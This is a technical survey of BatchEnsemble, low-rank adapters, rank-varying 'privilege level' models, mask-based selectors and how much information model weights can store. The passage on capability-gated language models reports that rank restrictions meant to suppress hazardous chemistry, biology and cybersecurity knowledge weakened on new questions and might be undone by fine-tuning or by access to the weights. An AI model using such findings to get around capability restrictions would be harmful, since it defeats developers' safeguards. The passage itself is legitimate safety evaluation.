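Batch normalization can make r matter even less. Multiplying a unit by a positive r multiplies both its average and its spread by r, so normalizing each member separately, right after the scaling, cancels r. A negative r leaves only its sign. If the members share one average and spread, differences in the size of r can still have an effect.

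We also can't infer from the cancellation how training proceeds. Training two factors that act only through their product can follow a different path from training a single factor, even though both versions can represent the same models.

### Random signs against normal starts

In a November 2025 comparison, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* tested whether the starting values of BatchEnsemble's scaling factors matter. It trained three versions that differed only in those values, each with four members, on CIFAR-10, using a Wide ResNet, separate normalization for each member and ten random seeds. It measured diversity with the same JSD as above.

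| | Random signs | Normal, σ = 0.5 | Normal, σ = 0.1 | Four separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 7.9% | 10.2% | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.258 | 0.363 | 0.440 | 0.221 |
| Calibration error | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| JSD | 0.106 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.086 |

With random signs, the members disagreed even more than separate networks did. With normal starts, they disagreed much less.

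The error rates exaggerate the advantage of random signs, though. Training stopped when results on validation images no longer improved, which took about 40 passes with random signs but only 12 to 14 with normal starts. In another version of the test, each member had partly different validation images, and the networks with normal starts trained for more than 50 passes. Their error rates fell to 7.8% for σ = 0.5 and 8.2% for σ = 0.1, about the same as the 8.1% for random signs. But their JSD stayed at 0.017 and 0.012, and their negative log-likelihood was still above 0.42, compared with 0.259 for random signs. Once training ran long enough, the choice of start made little difference to accuracy but still had a large effect on disagreement and on the quality of the probabilities.

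Holding out different validation images for each member also tested whether the members were independent. An image held out from member 1 was still used to train some other members. If the members were separate models, member 1 would do no better on its held-out images than on new ones. With normal starts, members did about as well on their own held-out images as on their training images, and clearly worse on the test set. The shared weights had carried information from one member's training into another. With random signs, the gap between training and validation results was more typical, which suggests much less leakage.

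With random signs, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than separate networks did, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). BatchEnsemble's error rate was still 1.2 points higher, probably because its individual members were weaker.

Some large-scale work on image models has used normally distributed starting values, and the paper found no direct comparison with random signs at that scale. The paper's networks had about 2.7 million parameters, and much larger ones might behave differently.

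### Results that favour BatchEnsemble

The TU Wien team acknowledges that Wen and colleagues got better results in 2020 and attributes the difference largely to scale. The 2020 paper used networks that the team describes as wider and deeper, and trained them for 250 to 375 passes instead of 75. Longer training is a plausible cause, but network size is a less convincing one. A standard ResNet-32 with four times the usual number of filters has roughly 7.4 million parameters, fewer than the 11.2 million in the team's ResNet-18. A larger network would also improve the single-model baseline, and BatchEnsemble beat a single network of the same size by 2 points on CIFAR-100.

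The starting values are another likely cause. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* says its normal starting values follow the original implementation, but Wen and colleagues describe using random signs. The TU Wien experiments did not include random signs, so they cannot separate the effect of the starting values from the effect of shorter training.

The 2020 test with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images is also indirect evidence that the members differ. BatchEnsemble beat a single network by a large margin in that test, which would be hard to explain if its members were copies.

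*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, a second evaluation from January 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the TU Wien team's. BatchEnsemble's predictions and uncertainty estimates were about as good as those of ten separate networks, and sometimes better. The tests used ten-member ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series. The networks for the tabular data had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the scaling factors started with random signs.

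However, BatchEnsemble's members did not always disagree as much as separate networks. On census data used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, BatchEnsemble was the most accurate method, but its JSD was 0.007, compared with 0.027 for separate networks. On breast cancer data, BatchEnsemble's JSD was higher, at 0.016 compared with 0.007.

For California house prices, the researchers also kept examples with extreme values of two important features out of training and put them in the test set. The variance between members' predictions rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for separate networks. BatchEnsemble's members therefore disagreed more on unfamiliar examples, but much less than separate networks did. The two methods still had about the same prediction error on this test set, roughly a third of the single network's.

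The researchers suggest that convolutional networks make it hard for members to diverge, because such networks reuse the same weights across an image. They admit this does not explain the TU Wien result on digits, which came from a network without convolution. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) also counts against the explanation. It reports on a small convolutional network trained to recognize five industrial parts and then tested on ten parts that were not in the training data. With eight members, BatchEnsemble was 98.65% accurate on the known parts, compared with 98.53% for eight separate networks and 97.72% for one. Its members also disagreed with each other about as much as the separate networks did, rarely on known parts and often on new ones.

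Small layers may help members differ, because they have more scaling factors per weight. In a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, a member has 64 scaling factors for 1,024 weights, or about 6%. In a layer with 1,000 of each, it has 0.2%. But the TU Wien digit network was also small, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, and its members were still very similar. Its normal start is therefore a more likely explanation, although no test in these papers compares the two starts on that network.

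Diversity among its members is not the only source of BatchEnsemble's benefit. In the TabM experiments on tabular data, BatchEnsemble beat networks that shared no weights and so could differ in any way. LoMETab gives members more freedom to differ, but this added little.

Gorishniy and colleagues found that only the first layer's input scaling was critical. This fits the ReLU argument, because the first layer has no earlier output scaling that could merge with its input scaling. By contrast, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* tried every combination of input scaling, output scaling and separate biases, and no reduced version consistently matched the full one. The benefit of the extra vectors may depend on the data and on the vectors' initial signs.

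### What to measure in a given case

The simplest measure is **prediction disagreement**, the share of inputs on which two members give different answers. It depends on the members' accuracy. Two members that are each 94% accurate can disagree on at most 12% of inputs, because at least one must be wrong whenever they differ. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 11.3% of inputs (2 × 0.94 × 0.06). Separately trained networks also share many mistakes, so the fairest comparison is with the disagreement between such networks on the same data.

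The test should include unfamiliar inputs, where disagreement is most useful. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* combines the two cases in one score,

2(1 − D_known) D_new / ((1 − D_known) + D_new),

where D_known and D_new are the rates of disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With rates of 2% and 60%, the score is 0.74. Members that never disagree on unfamiliar inputs score zero, however well they do on familiar ones.

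A cosine similarity near 1 between members' weights in every layer is strong evidence that the members are close to copies. A low similarity is weaker evidence that they differ, because scaling factors in different layers can cancel, which changes the weights without changing the outputs. In a plain ReLU network, it helps to merge the size of each r into the next layer's input factor before comparing members.

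Another check is to measure the error along a straight line from one member's weights to the other's. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, using two BatchEnsemble members, each trained to imitate a different, separately trained network. The error rose between the two members, so they lay in different low-error regions. The rise disappeared when the team started all scaling factors at 1 and kept pulling them back towards 1 during training. They could then average the two members' weights into one working network.

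A rise in error halfway between two members does not prove that they behave differently. With random signs, about half of the weights start with opposite signs in any two members. Those weights cancel at the halfway point, which can raise the error even if both members give similar answers.

Making members less accurate is an easy way to make them disagree, so it helps to test each one alone and compare it with an ordinary network of the same size. If the members and the average of their predictions are only as accurate as that network, ensembling has not improved accuracy. If the average beats the members but not the ordinary network, it has only made up for accuracy the members lost by sharing weights.

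The comparison with an ordinary network matters because a single network can be more accurate than the members' averaged predictions, as Nam and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. Averaging the predictions of the two members whose weights were separated by a rise in error gave 78.50% accuracy. A single network trained to imitate the average of the same two teachers reached 79.15%, and the network made by averaging the more similar members' weights reached 79.16%.

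## What do additive low-rank changes allow that scaling does not?

BatchEnsemble's scaling can strengthen, weaken or reverse the connections in W, but it can't create new ones. A low-rank adapter can. It leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, so the layer computes

y = (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).

For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, A is a q × n matrix and B is an m × q matrix, where q is the adapter's rank. The adapter has q(m + n) parameters. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 parameters, 1.6% as many as W. A rank-one adapter has 2,000, the same number as a BatchEnsemble member's two vectors.

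Suppose W = [[2, 0], [3, 4]]. The zero means the first output doesn't depend on the second input. Scaling multiplies this entry by r₁s₂, so it stays zero whatever the two factors are. An adapter with the column (1, 0) as B and the row (0, 5) as A adds [[0, 5], [0, 0]], so the first output now depends on both inputs. For x = (1, 2), y changes from (2, 11) to (12, 11).

Trained weights are seldom exactly zero, but additive changes can still do things that scaling can't. Each row of A measures how strongly the input contains some pattern, and the matching column of B adds that measurement to the outputs in any proportions. The pattern need not resemble any row of W. Scaling can also change a unit's pattern. For example, s = (1, −1) turns the row (1, 1) into (1, −1). But s applies to every row alike, and r can only strengthen, weaken or flip the sign of a whole row, so scaling can't change one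 unit's pattern independently of the others. The adapter in the example did this, leaving the second row unchanged.

Scaling can make some high-rank changes with fewer parameters than an additive adapter needs. For example, setting every entry of r to 2 and every entry of s to 1 doubles every weight. This change equals W itself, so if W has rank 1,000, an adapter needs rank 1,000 to match it, which takes twice as many parameters as W.

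### Removing an adapter

Training never changes W, so leaving out the term B(Ax) gives exactly the original outputs. A program that serves only one adapter can also add BA to W in advance. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the adapter then adds no delay.

Subtracting BA afterwards restores W in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can leave an error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.01 to a weight of 1 gives 1.0078, and subtracting 0.01 again gives 0.9961. Keeping a copy of W or never merging the adapter avoids this error.

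### Serving many adapters from one model

Requests for different adapters can share one copy of W, even within a single batch. At each layer, the program works as follows:

1. Stack the inputs of all the requests and multiply them by W in one operation.
2. Group the inputs by adapter and multiply each group by its own A, which shrinks every input to q numbers.
3. Multiply the results by the same adapter's B, which expands them to full size.
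4. Add each result to the output for the request it belongs to.

Steps 2 and 3 take longer than their small amount of arithmetic suggests. *ALTO* (2026), which divides the work the same way to train many adapters at once, explains that arithmetic speed limits the large multiplication, while memory speed limits the small ones.

In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed a batch of 256 requests. When the number of different adapters rose from 8 to 128, the time to generate one token rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for Mistral-7B. Part of the slowdown occurred because the standard software reserved enough processor blocks for each adapter to handle the whole batch. An adapter with 10 requests got 16 blocks and used one. At 128 adapters, reserving only enough blocks for the largest group of requests sharing an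 adapter cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%.

Memory is the other limit, especially for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many parallel blocks called experts and use only a few for each token, but every expert needs its own adapter matrices. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-64 adapter takes 1.05 GB for Llama3-70B, a 140 GB model without experts, but 6.18 GB for a 60 GB Qwen3 model with 128 experts. A request whose adapter isn't in the processor's memory has to wait for space. In a test with 256 adapters for the Mixtral 8x7B model, when only a small share of them fitted at once, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token, against a target of a quarter of a second.

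To address this, Chen and colleagues put the adapters on separate machines. At each expert layer, the main model sends its activations to these machines and multiplies them by W while the machines compute the adapter's contribution. They report that the system can handle 3.05 times as many requests within strict time limits, although this figure is an average in their abstract and a maximum in their introduction.

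Real use is less varied than these tests. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) examined an image-generation service in which 77.7% of requests used no adapter, 20.7% used one and only 1.6% used several. Requests without an adapter took 23.6 seconds to run, and those with one took 39.2 seconds.

### Two adapters at once

With two adapters active, a layer computes

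y = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x.

Within this layer, the effects of the two adapters add. The first adapter works as it did alone if the second contributes nothing on the first one's inputs, which requires A₂x = 0 for each such input x. Otherwise, the second adapter changes the outputs on a task it was never trained for.

Even when both shifts are harmless separately, they can cause harm together in the next step. Suppose a ReLU unit's input is −1.5 and each adapter adds 1. With either adapter alone, the input is −0.5 and the unit still outputs 0. With both, the input is 0.5 and the unit outputs 0.5.

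Many researchers have tried to prevent interference by making adapters orthogonal, or perpendicular. For rank-one adapters b₁a₁ᵀ and b₂a₂ᵀ, where each a is the pattern that the adapter measures and each b is the direction in which it changes the outputs, the overlap between the two matrices is

(a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂).

The overlap is zero if either pair is perpendicular. But the second adapter's contribution on an input x is b₂(a₂·x), which can be large even when the overlap is zero. Two orthogonal adapters can therefore both be active on the same input, and later layers receive both changes.

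The experiments fit this picture fairly well. *LoRI* (2025) builds adapters that are very likely to be nearly orthogonal in a large layer and compares two ways of merging them. Concatenating the factors, so that B₁ and B₂ sit side by side and A₁ is stacked on A₂, gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the factors first gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁,

which includes two products that no one trained. *LoRI* reports that concatenation was better at reducing interference between tasks.

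Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, went further and made the outputs of merged adapters strictly orthogonal. Merging is typically used to combine an adapter for an object with one for an artistic style. Their method removed direct interference but didn't produce the clean separation of meanings that earlier work had led them to expect. Orthogonality is a property of the output vectors and doesn't ensure that the rest of the network will treat "this object" and "in this style" as independent instructions.

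Orthogonal adapters can still score better on benchmarks. *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation* (2025) describes an earlier method that separates the size of each adapter's update from its direction and pushes the directions apart. This method outperformed plain addition, particularly when the adapters were trained on dissimilar subjects. Reducing interference between adapters can raise the average score without making their skills combine.

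Another approach is to choose the adapters for each input. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) gives high weights to the adapters that seem relevant and almost none to the others, which suppresses them much as A₂x = 0 would. It merged the top 20 adapters for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found no sign that destructive interference was a dominant effect. Part of the evidence is indirect, since it relies on benchmark scores staying stable.

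### How much can a small change do?

Full fine-tuning would change W by some matrix D. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces in perpendicular directions, each with a strength. The closest rank-q approximation of D keeps the q strongest pieces. If D has three pieces with strengths 10, 1 and 1, a rank-one adapter can capture 100/102, or 98%, of D's squared size (the sum of the squared strengths). If D has 1,000 pieces of equal strength, a rank-8 adapter captures only 0.8%. An adapter can therefore match full fine-tuning closely when the new task needs changes in only a few directions. It may also do well when D has high rank, because a different, lower-rank change might serve the task equally well.

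Results on small models are mixed. Adapters did somewhat worse than full fine-tuning in the *RanDeS* language tests and in the experiment by Marek and colleagues. But El Feghali and colleagues found that a 180-million-parameter model learned Spanish about as well with an adapter 1% of its size as with their own method, which retrains 5% of the model's weights.

An adapter with few parameters can still affect behaviour broadly. A rank-one adapter adds b(a·x) to a layer's output, so it always pushes in the direction b, with a strength that depends on the input. If a·x is large for just a few inputs, the adapter affects only those. If it is similar for nearly all inputs, the adapter pushes nearly every answer the same way, whatever the subject. How much this changes the model's behaviour depends on what later layers do with b.

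An adapter can still affect an answer after it is switched off, because language models store intermediate results for the text so far and reuse them for each new token. Li and colleagues kept the adapter on while the model read the prompt, then switched it off partway through the answer without clearing the stored results. On medical exam questions, the Llama model kept its adapter for only one token of the answer, which avoided 92% of the adapter's computation during generation and lowered accuracy by 0.63 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on mathematics and science questions.

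When Mistral-7B wrote database queries, switching the adapter off after two tokens gave worse results than switching it off before the first token. The adapter apparently began queries in a way that the original model had trouble completing. So although removing an adapter restores the original weights at once, the original behaviour returns fully only when the model starts again from the prompt.

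### Varying the rank of the whole matrix

An adapter adds a low-rank change to a complete W. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, factorize W itself and vary how much of it the model uses. They replace a weight matrix with a product BA of high rank and keep only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_g a_gᵀ.

The selector is a single number, g, called the privilege level. For example, [[3, 1], [1, 3]] is the sum of two rank-one matrices, [[2, 2], [2, 2]] and [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. With g = 2, the layer uses both and turns (1, 2) into (5, 7). With g = 1, it uses only the first and gives (6, 6); its two outputs are then equal for every input. Adding the second matrix back restores (5, 7).

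Simply cutting the rank of a trained model ruins it, because training never prepared the leading pieces to work alone. Rauba and colleagues therefore start from the singular value decomposition and fine-tune the factors. Each training step runs the model twice, once at full rank and once at a random lower rank, and minimizes

e^(−s_max) L_max + s_max + e^(−s_g) L_g + s_g,

where L is the prediction error at each rank and s is a trained number that sets its weight. For a fixed L, the best s is log L, which gives that error a weight of 1/L. The larger errors at low rank therefore don't dominate training. Full rank can always be restored exactly, but it gives the fine-tuned model, not the original one as removing an adapter does.

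The table shows accuracy at full rank and at one-sixteenth of full rank for three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The three artificial tasks were checking whether brackets balance, comparing the lengths of two strings and finding a short string inside a longer one.

| Model | Brackets | Length | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% → 92% | 99% → 71% | 100% → 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 99% → 87% | 99% → 96% | 100% → 76% |
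| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% → 98% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 97% |

Harder examples of each task generally failed first. But comparing lengths was the most affected task in Qwen and the least affected in Pythia, so a given rank doesn't correspond to a fixed set of abilities, and Rauba and colleagues don't claim that it does.

One policy starts every request at the lowest rank and raises the rank while the model is uncertain. With this policy, Qwen reached 90% accuracy on the substring task at an average rank of 178 out of 896. The policy suits a developer who wants to use no more rank than a task needs, but not one who wants to restrict access, because harder questions get a higher rank.

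Withholding a particular subject requires setting each matrix's rank separately. Rauba and colleagues found that reducing the rank of a single matrix had little effect on school and university subjects in most cases, but a few reductions damaged specific subjects. They then searched for combinations of reductions that lowered Qwen's scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, and reported little damage elsewhere.

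A follow-up that shares one of its authors gives reason for caution. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) gave each of 84 matrices in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ten possible ranks, for 10⁸⁴ settings in all. They searched for settings that suppressed hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and tested the chosen ones on new questions. Suppression was at most half as strong as in the search, and performance on related harmless subjects fell more than the search had indicated. The cybersecurity setting suppressed nothing on the new questions, and no cybersecurity setting stayed within their limit on damage to fluency.

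They also combined restrictions by taking the lower of the two ranks for each matrix. On the new questions, suppression generally persisted or grew stronger, and no combination significantly undid it. However, combining restrictions sometimes harmed other abilities. Of 92 harmless questions that the model answered correctly under the biology setting and under the chemistry setting, it got three wrong when the two were combined. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 point and each restriction reduces the lead by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves the right answer ahead by 0.4, but both together put it behind by 0.2. The same threshold effect can make two harmless adapters interfere.

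Reducing the rank of a single matrix raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points, so a lower rank doesn't always mean less ability. A higher rank includes all the columns available at a lower one, but it also adds pieces that the user can't switch off, and these can make an answer worse.

Rauba and colleagues argue that low rank removes an ability rather than just hiding it. They told Pythia-1B to refuse the bracket task and trained a linear classifier to read the right answer from its activations. The classifier succeeded at ranks of 512 and above but fell to near chance at 64 and below. But the model's ordinary accuracy had also collapsed at those low ranks, so the test doesn't show that the method can remove one ability while leaving others intact.

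Their paper is also inconsistent about how secure the restriction is. They argue in an appendix that repeated questions can't recover a suppressed ability, but warn in the impact statement that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning might. Both teams assume that the developer runs the model and sets the ranks. El Feghali and colleagues point out that the method gives no protection once the weights are public, since anyone with all the factors can use them at full rank.

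A layer with variable rank doesn't always need less computation than an ordinary one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, multiplying by the two factors at rank g takes 2,000g multiplications, which exceeds the ordinary layer's million once g passes 500. *FlexRank* (2026), a related method for fitting one model to different devices, rewrites the factors so that part of one becomes an identity matrix, which needs no multiplication. This reduces the count to (2,000 − g)g, or 960,000 instead of 1,600,000 at rank 800. It has to rewrite the factors for each rank, so it suits a device that keeps one rank better than a service that changes rank with every request.

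## Where is each model's information stored, and what does another model cost?

The results of training an adapter are stored in BA, not in W, so removing the adapter removes them. The key to a sum of models is not trained, so removing it leaves all the trained information in place. The location of the trained information determines how much storage an extra model needs and how much a developer withholds by keeping a selector private.

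### Where training puts its results

The comparison in this table is an inference from the methods' definitions, not an experimental finding.

| Technique | Contents of W | Contents of the selector |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter superposition | Everything learned, for every model | Random signs, angles or rotations |
| Supermasks over random weights | Random numbers | Everything learned for one task |
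| BatchEnsemble, tasks in sequence | What the first task taught | What the current task taught |
| Low-rank adapter | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |

In parameter superposition, Cheung and colleagues draw the keys at random and train only W. With supermasks, Wortsman and colleagues instead draw W at random and train only the masks. The random parts, which are the keys in the first method and W in the second, contain nothing learned in training, because a program could regenerate them from a short random seed.

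We can't tell where a model's information is stored just from knowing that its selector is a mask. PackNet uses masks too, but it trains the weights, and its masks mainly record which weights belong to which task. A developer who withheld task 3's mask would still hand over every weight trained for task 3.

BatchEnsemble falls between the two extremes. Wortsman and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of the division. They used twenty tasks made from CIFAR-100, each with five classes, so guessing would score 20%. Every version in the table had a new output layer trained for each task.

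| | Output layer only | Output layer and scaling vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random W | 50.00% | 74.96% |
| W trained on the first task | 70.60% | 79.75% |

With a random W, the vectors and output layers hold everything learned, and they reach 74.96%. Training W first adds less than 5 points. But someone who had only the trained W, and trained a new output layer for it, would still get 70.60%. Withholding the vectors would cost that person about 9 points. (The 79.75% comes from Wen and colleagues and the other figures from new runs, so small differences mean little.)

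Where the learned information is stored also affects how accuracy changes as tasks are added. In the smaller of the two networks tested on shuffled digits, the keyed sum's accuracy had fallen to 36.7% by 250 tasks. BatchEnsemble's fell only from 88.85% after ten tasks to 88.21% after 250. Each new BatchEnsemble task adds its own storage, while all the models in a keyed sum share a fixed amount.

### What a withheld selector withholds

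Information theory limits how much a secret selector can hold back. If we measure information as a reduction in uncertainty about the training data, then

information in W and the selector together − information in W alone ≤ length of the selector in bits.

A key of s bits can't reduce anyone's uncertainty by more than s bits. For a layer with 1,024 inputs, a sign key is 1,024 bits long, so a developer who publishes a keyed sum and keeps the key withholds at most 128 bytes per layer of what the models learned. The key restricts access to information that is still in the published sum. The same is true of the secret rearrangement that El Feghali and colleagues use, if a short seed generates it.

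A lock can still be strong when everything it protects is stored behind it. An encrypted file contains the whole document, yet nobody can read it by guessing a 256-bit key. The protection then depends on how hard it is to find the key or work around it. Sign keys look weak here because a partly correct key already recovers part of the signal, so an attacker can start with a partial key and improve it.

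A larger selector can keep more of a capability out of W, but its length is only an upper limit, and W may already contain most of the capability. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, on top of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The ability to read and solve such problems doesn't fit in 26 bytes, so nearly all of it must have been in the model already.

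Keeping those 13 numbers secret would therefore achieve little, since anyone with the model and some problems with known answers could train their own. They would need reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, because supervised fine-tuning took updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance.

The same caution applies to switching off a larger adapter. *Tina* (2025) trains reasoning with low-rank adapters and says that users can then toggle reasoning without keeping several full models. But its base model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was already trained to reason, so the user still has a reasoning model with the adapter off.

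Withholding a selector therefore withholds a capability only to the extent that the selector contains the learned information. Withholding an adapter would be much more effective if it added facts absent from the model's pre-training data than if it helped the model use information already in its weights.

### Storing one more model

The table gives the storage needed to add one more version of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, if every trained number takes 32 bits. A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a MiB is 1,024 KiB.

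| Addition | What the file contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1,048,576 weights | 4 MiB |
| Arbitrary permutation of all weights | about 19.5 million bits | 2.3 MiB |
| Binary mask | 1,048,576 bits | 128 KiB |
| Rank-8 adapter | 16,384 numbers | 64 KiB |
| BatchEnsemble vectors | 2,048 numbers | 8 KiB |
| Sign key | 1,024 bits | 128 bytes |

Specifying one permutation of N weights takes log₂(N!) bits, or about N(log₂N − 1.44), because there are N! possible orders. With N = 1,048,576, that is 18.6 bits per weight. But a program can generate a random permutation from a seed of a few dozen bytes, and it can generate random sign keys the same way. This works only for selectors chosen at random, since a short seed will almost certainly not reproduce a trained mask or adapter.

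A trained mask that keeps few weights can still be stored in less than one bit per weight. Wortsman and colleagues store the positions of the kept weights as 16-bit integers, which saves space when the mask keeps fewer than one weight in sixteen. For this layer, a mask that kept 5% of the weights would take about 102 KiB instead of 128 KiB.

Applying a mask also takes time. Wortsman and colleagues estimate from the memory speed of a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card that masking a ResNet-50 takes about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 25 for the whole forward pass. Masks therefore suit a device that does one task at a time. They work less well on a server with a mixed batch of requests, because a mask changes individual entries of W, so requests that use different masks can't share one multiplication as they can with adapters or scaling vectors.

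### A hundred tasks from ImageNet

Wortsman and colleagues tested supermasks on the 100-task ImageNet benchmark that Wen and colleagues built for BatchEnsemble. All the methods use a ResNet-50, and the user specifies which task to perform.

| Method | Average accuracy | Storage for all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supermasks, largest | 89.58% | 195 million bytes |
| Supermasks, middle | 88.68% | 101 million bytes |
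| Supermasks, smallest | 86.37% | 65.5 million bytes |
| BatchEnsemble | 81.50% | 125 million bytes |
| Separate networks | 92.55% | 10.2 billion bytes |

The middle version beats BatchEnsemble by 7 points and takes less space. The masks are very sparse. At two bytes per kept weight, the smallest mask can keep at most about 1.4% of the network's weights.

This comparison is partly fair because both methods use the same network and benchmark, both are given the task identity, and the byte counts for supermasks include the normalization statistics that each task needs. But Wortsman and colleagues took the accuracies for BatchEnsemble and the separate networks from the 2020 paper instead of rerunning the experiments. The training recipes may therefore differ, which could explain some of the 7 points.

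The storage comparison depends heavily on the number of tasks. W takes up about 100 million of BatchEnsemble's 125 million bytes, whereas supermasks need only a seed for W. That is a one-off saving, and each further task adds 0.2 to 0.3 million bytes to BatchEnsemble but 0.7 to 2 million to supermasks. If those rates held, the largest masks would take more space than BatchEnsemble from about 60 tasks onwards, and the smallest from about 250. On a device that already stores a trained ResNet-50, BatchEnsemble would be the smaller addition from the first task.

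BatchEnsemble also had a poor W, which had learned only the ten classes of the first task. Training W this way is part of the published method, so it's fair to count this weakness against BatchEnsemble, but less so against rank-one scaling in general, which might do better over weights trained on more varied images.

The CIFAR-100 tests compare the two methods on more equal terms. When both used random weights and almost the same storage (about 400,000 bytes for twenty tasks), supermasks scored 77.56% and BatchEnsemble 74.96%, a 2.6-point lead that is much smaller than the one on ImageNet. Supermasks increased their lead only with more storage, reaching 89.57% at 2.5 million bytes.

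The total for separate networks is slightly too high because it is 100 times the size of a ResNet-50 with 1,000 outputs, and each network needs only ten. Using smaller output layers would reduce the total by about 8%, to 9.4 billion bytes, which is still 48 times the size of the largest set of masks.

### How much can one set of weights hold?

At 128 bytes per key, or a single seed for all of them, a keyed sum seems to offer extra models almost for nothing. A counting argument shows why this can't continue. N weights of b bits each have only 2^(Nb) possible settings, so they hold at most Nb bits. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) uses the same product to estimate how many bits it takes to represent a whole model. Suppose each of K models needs I bits that it shares with none of the others, and each selector supplies s bits. Then

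K × I ≤ Nb + K × s.

For the layer above, Nb is 33.6 million. If each model needs I = 100,000 bits of its own and each key supplies s = 1,024 bits, the layer can hold at most 339 models, whichever keys are used. This limit doesn't apply to supermasks because s can be larger than I, and the total storage grows with every task.

The limit applies to unrelated models. If models have a lot in common, the weights need to store the common part only once, so many more models can fit. But this sharing also makes it harder to withhold one model without damaging another.

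Trained networks hold far less than Nb bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated how many bits the trained model's predictions would save when compressing the data, and added more data until the saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

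Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored no information. At 3.6 bits per weight, the layer in the example would hold 38 of those models instead of 339. This estimate is rough because it applies a whole-model figure to a single layer, and interference in a keyed sum could lower it further.

The masked Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet can be stored as a seed plus one bit for each of its roughly 69 million weights, or 8.6 million bytes. The ResNet-34's weights take 87 million bytes at 32 bits each, about ten times as much.

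Other estimates for language models vary with the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower figure comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on invented biographies. Their models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit after 100 times. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer models that had to memorize random answers. All these figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

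In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, the attention and feed-forward layers had 4,617 parameters. Storing all the facts in those layers would take 152 bits per parameter, which the counting limit rules out for 32-bit numbers.

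This is because of the embedding table, which holds a trained vector for every word in the vocabulary. In this experiment every person, place or thing in the facts had its own word, so the table grew with the data until it made up 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts, with signs of levelling off.

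Training also takes much longer as a model gets close to its capacity limit. Song and Ye fitted a formula to the number of passes their models needed to memorize random data. The formula gives about 37 passes when the data would fill a tenth of the model's estimated capacity, and about 3,100 when it would fill half.

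## Can a language model's knowledge be put in parts that switch on and off?

Ordinary training spreads what a language model learns about a subject across weights that it also uses for other subjects, so a mask found after training tends to remove too much or too little. Since 2024, researchers have tried reserving some parameters for a subject before training, directing what the model learns about that subject into them, and later deleting them or switching them off.

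### Letting the label choose which weights change

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that the later systems build on. The training program multiplies parts of each example's gradient by numbers, usually 0 or 1, that depend on the example's label. A zero stops the example from changing the corresponding weights.

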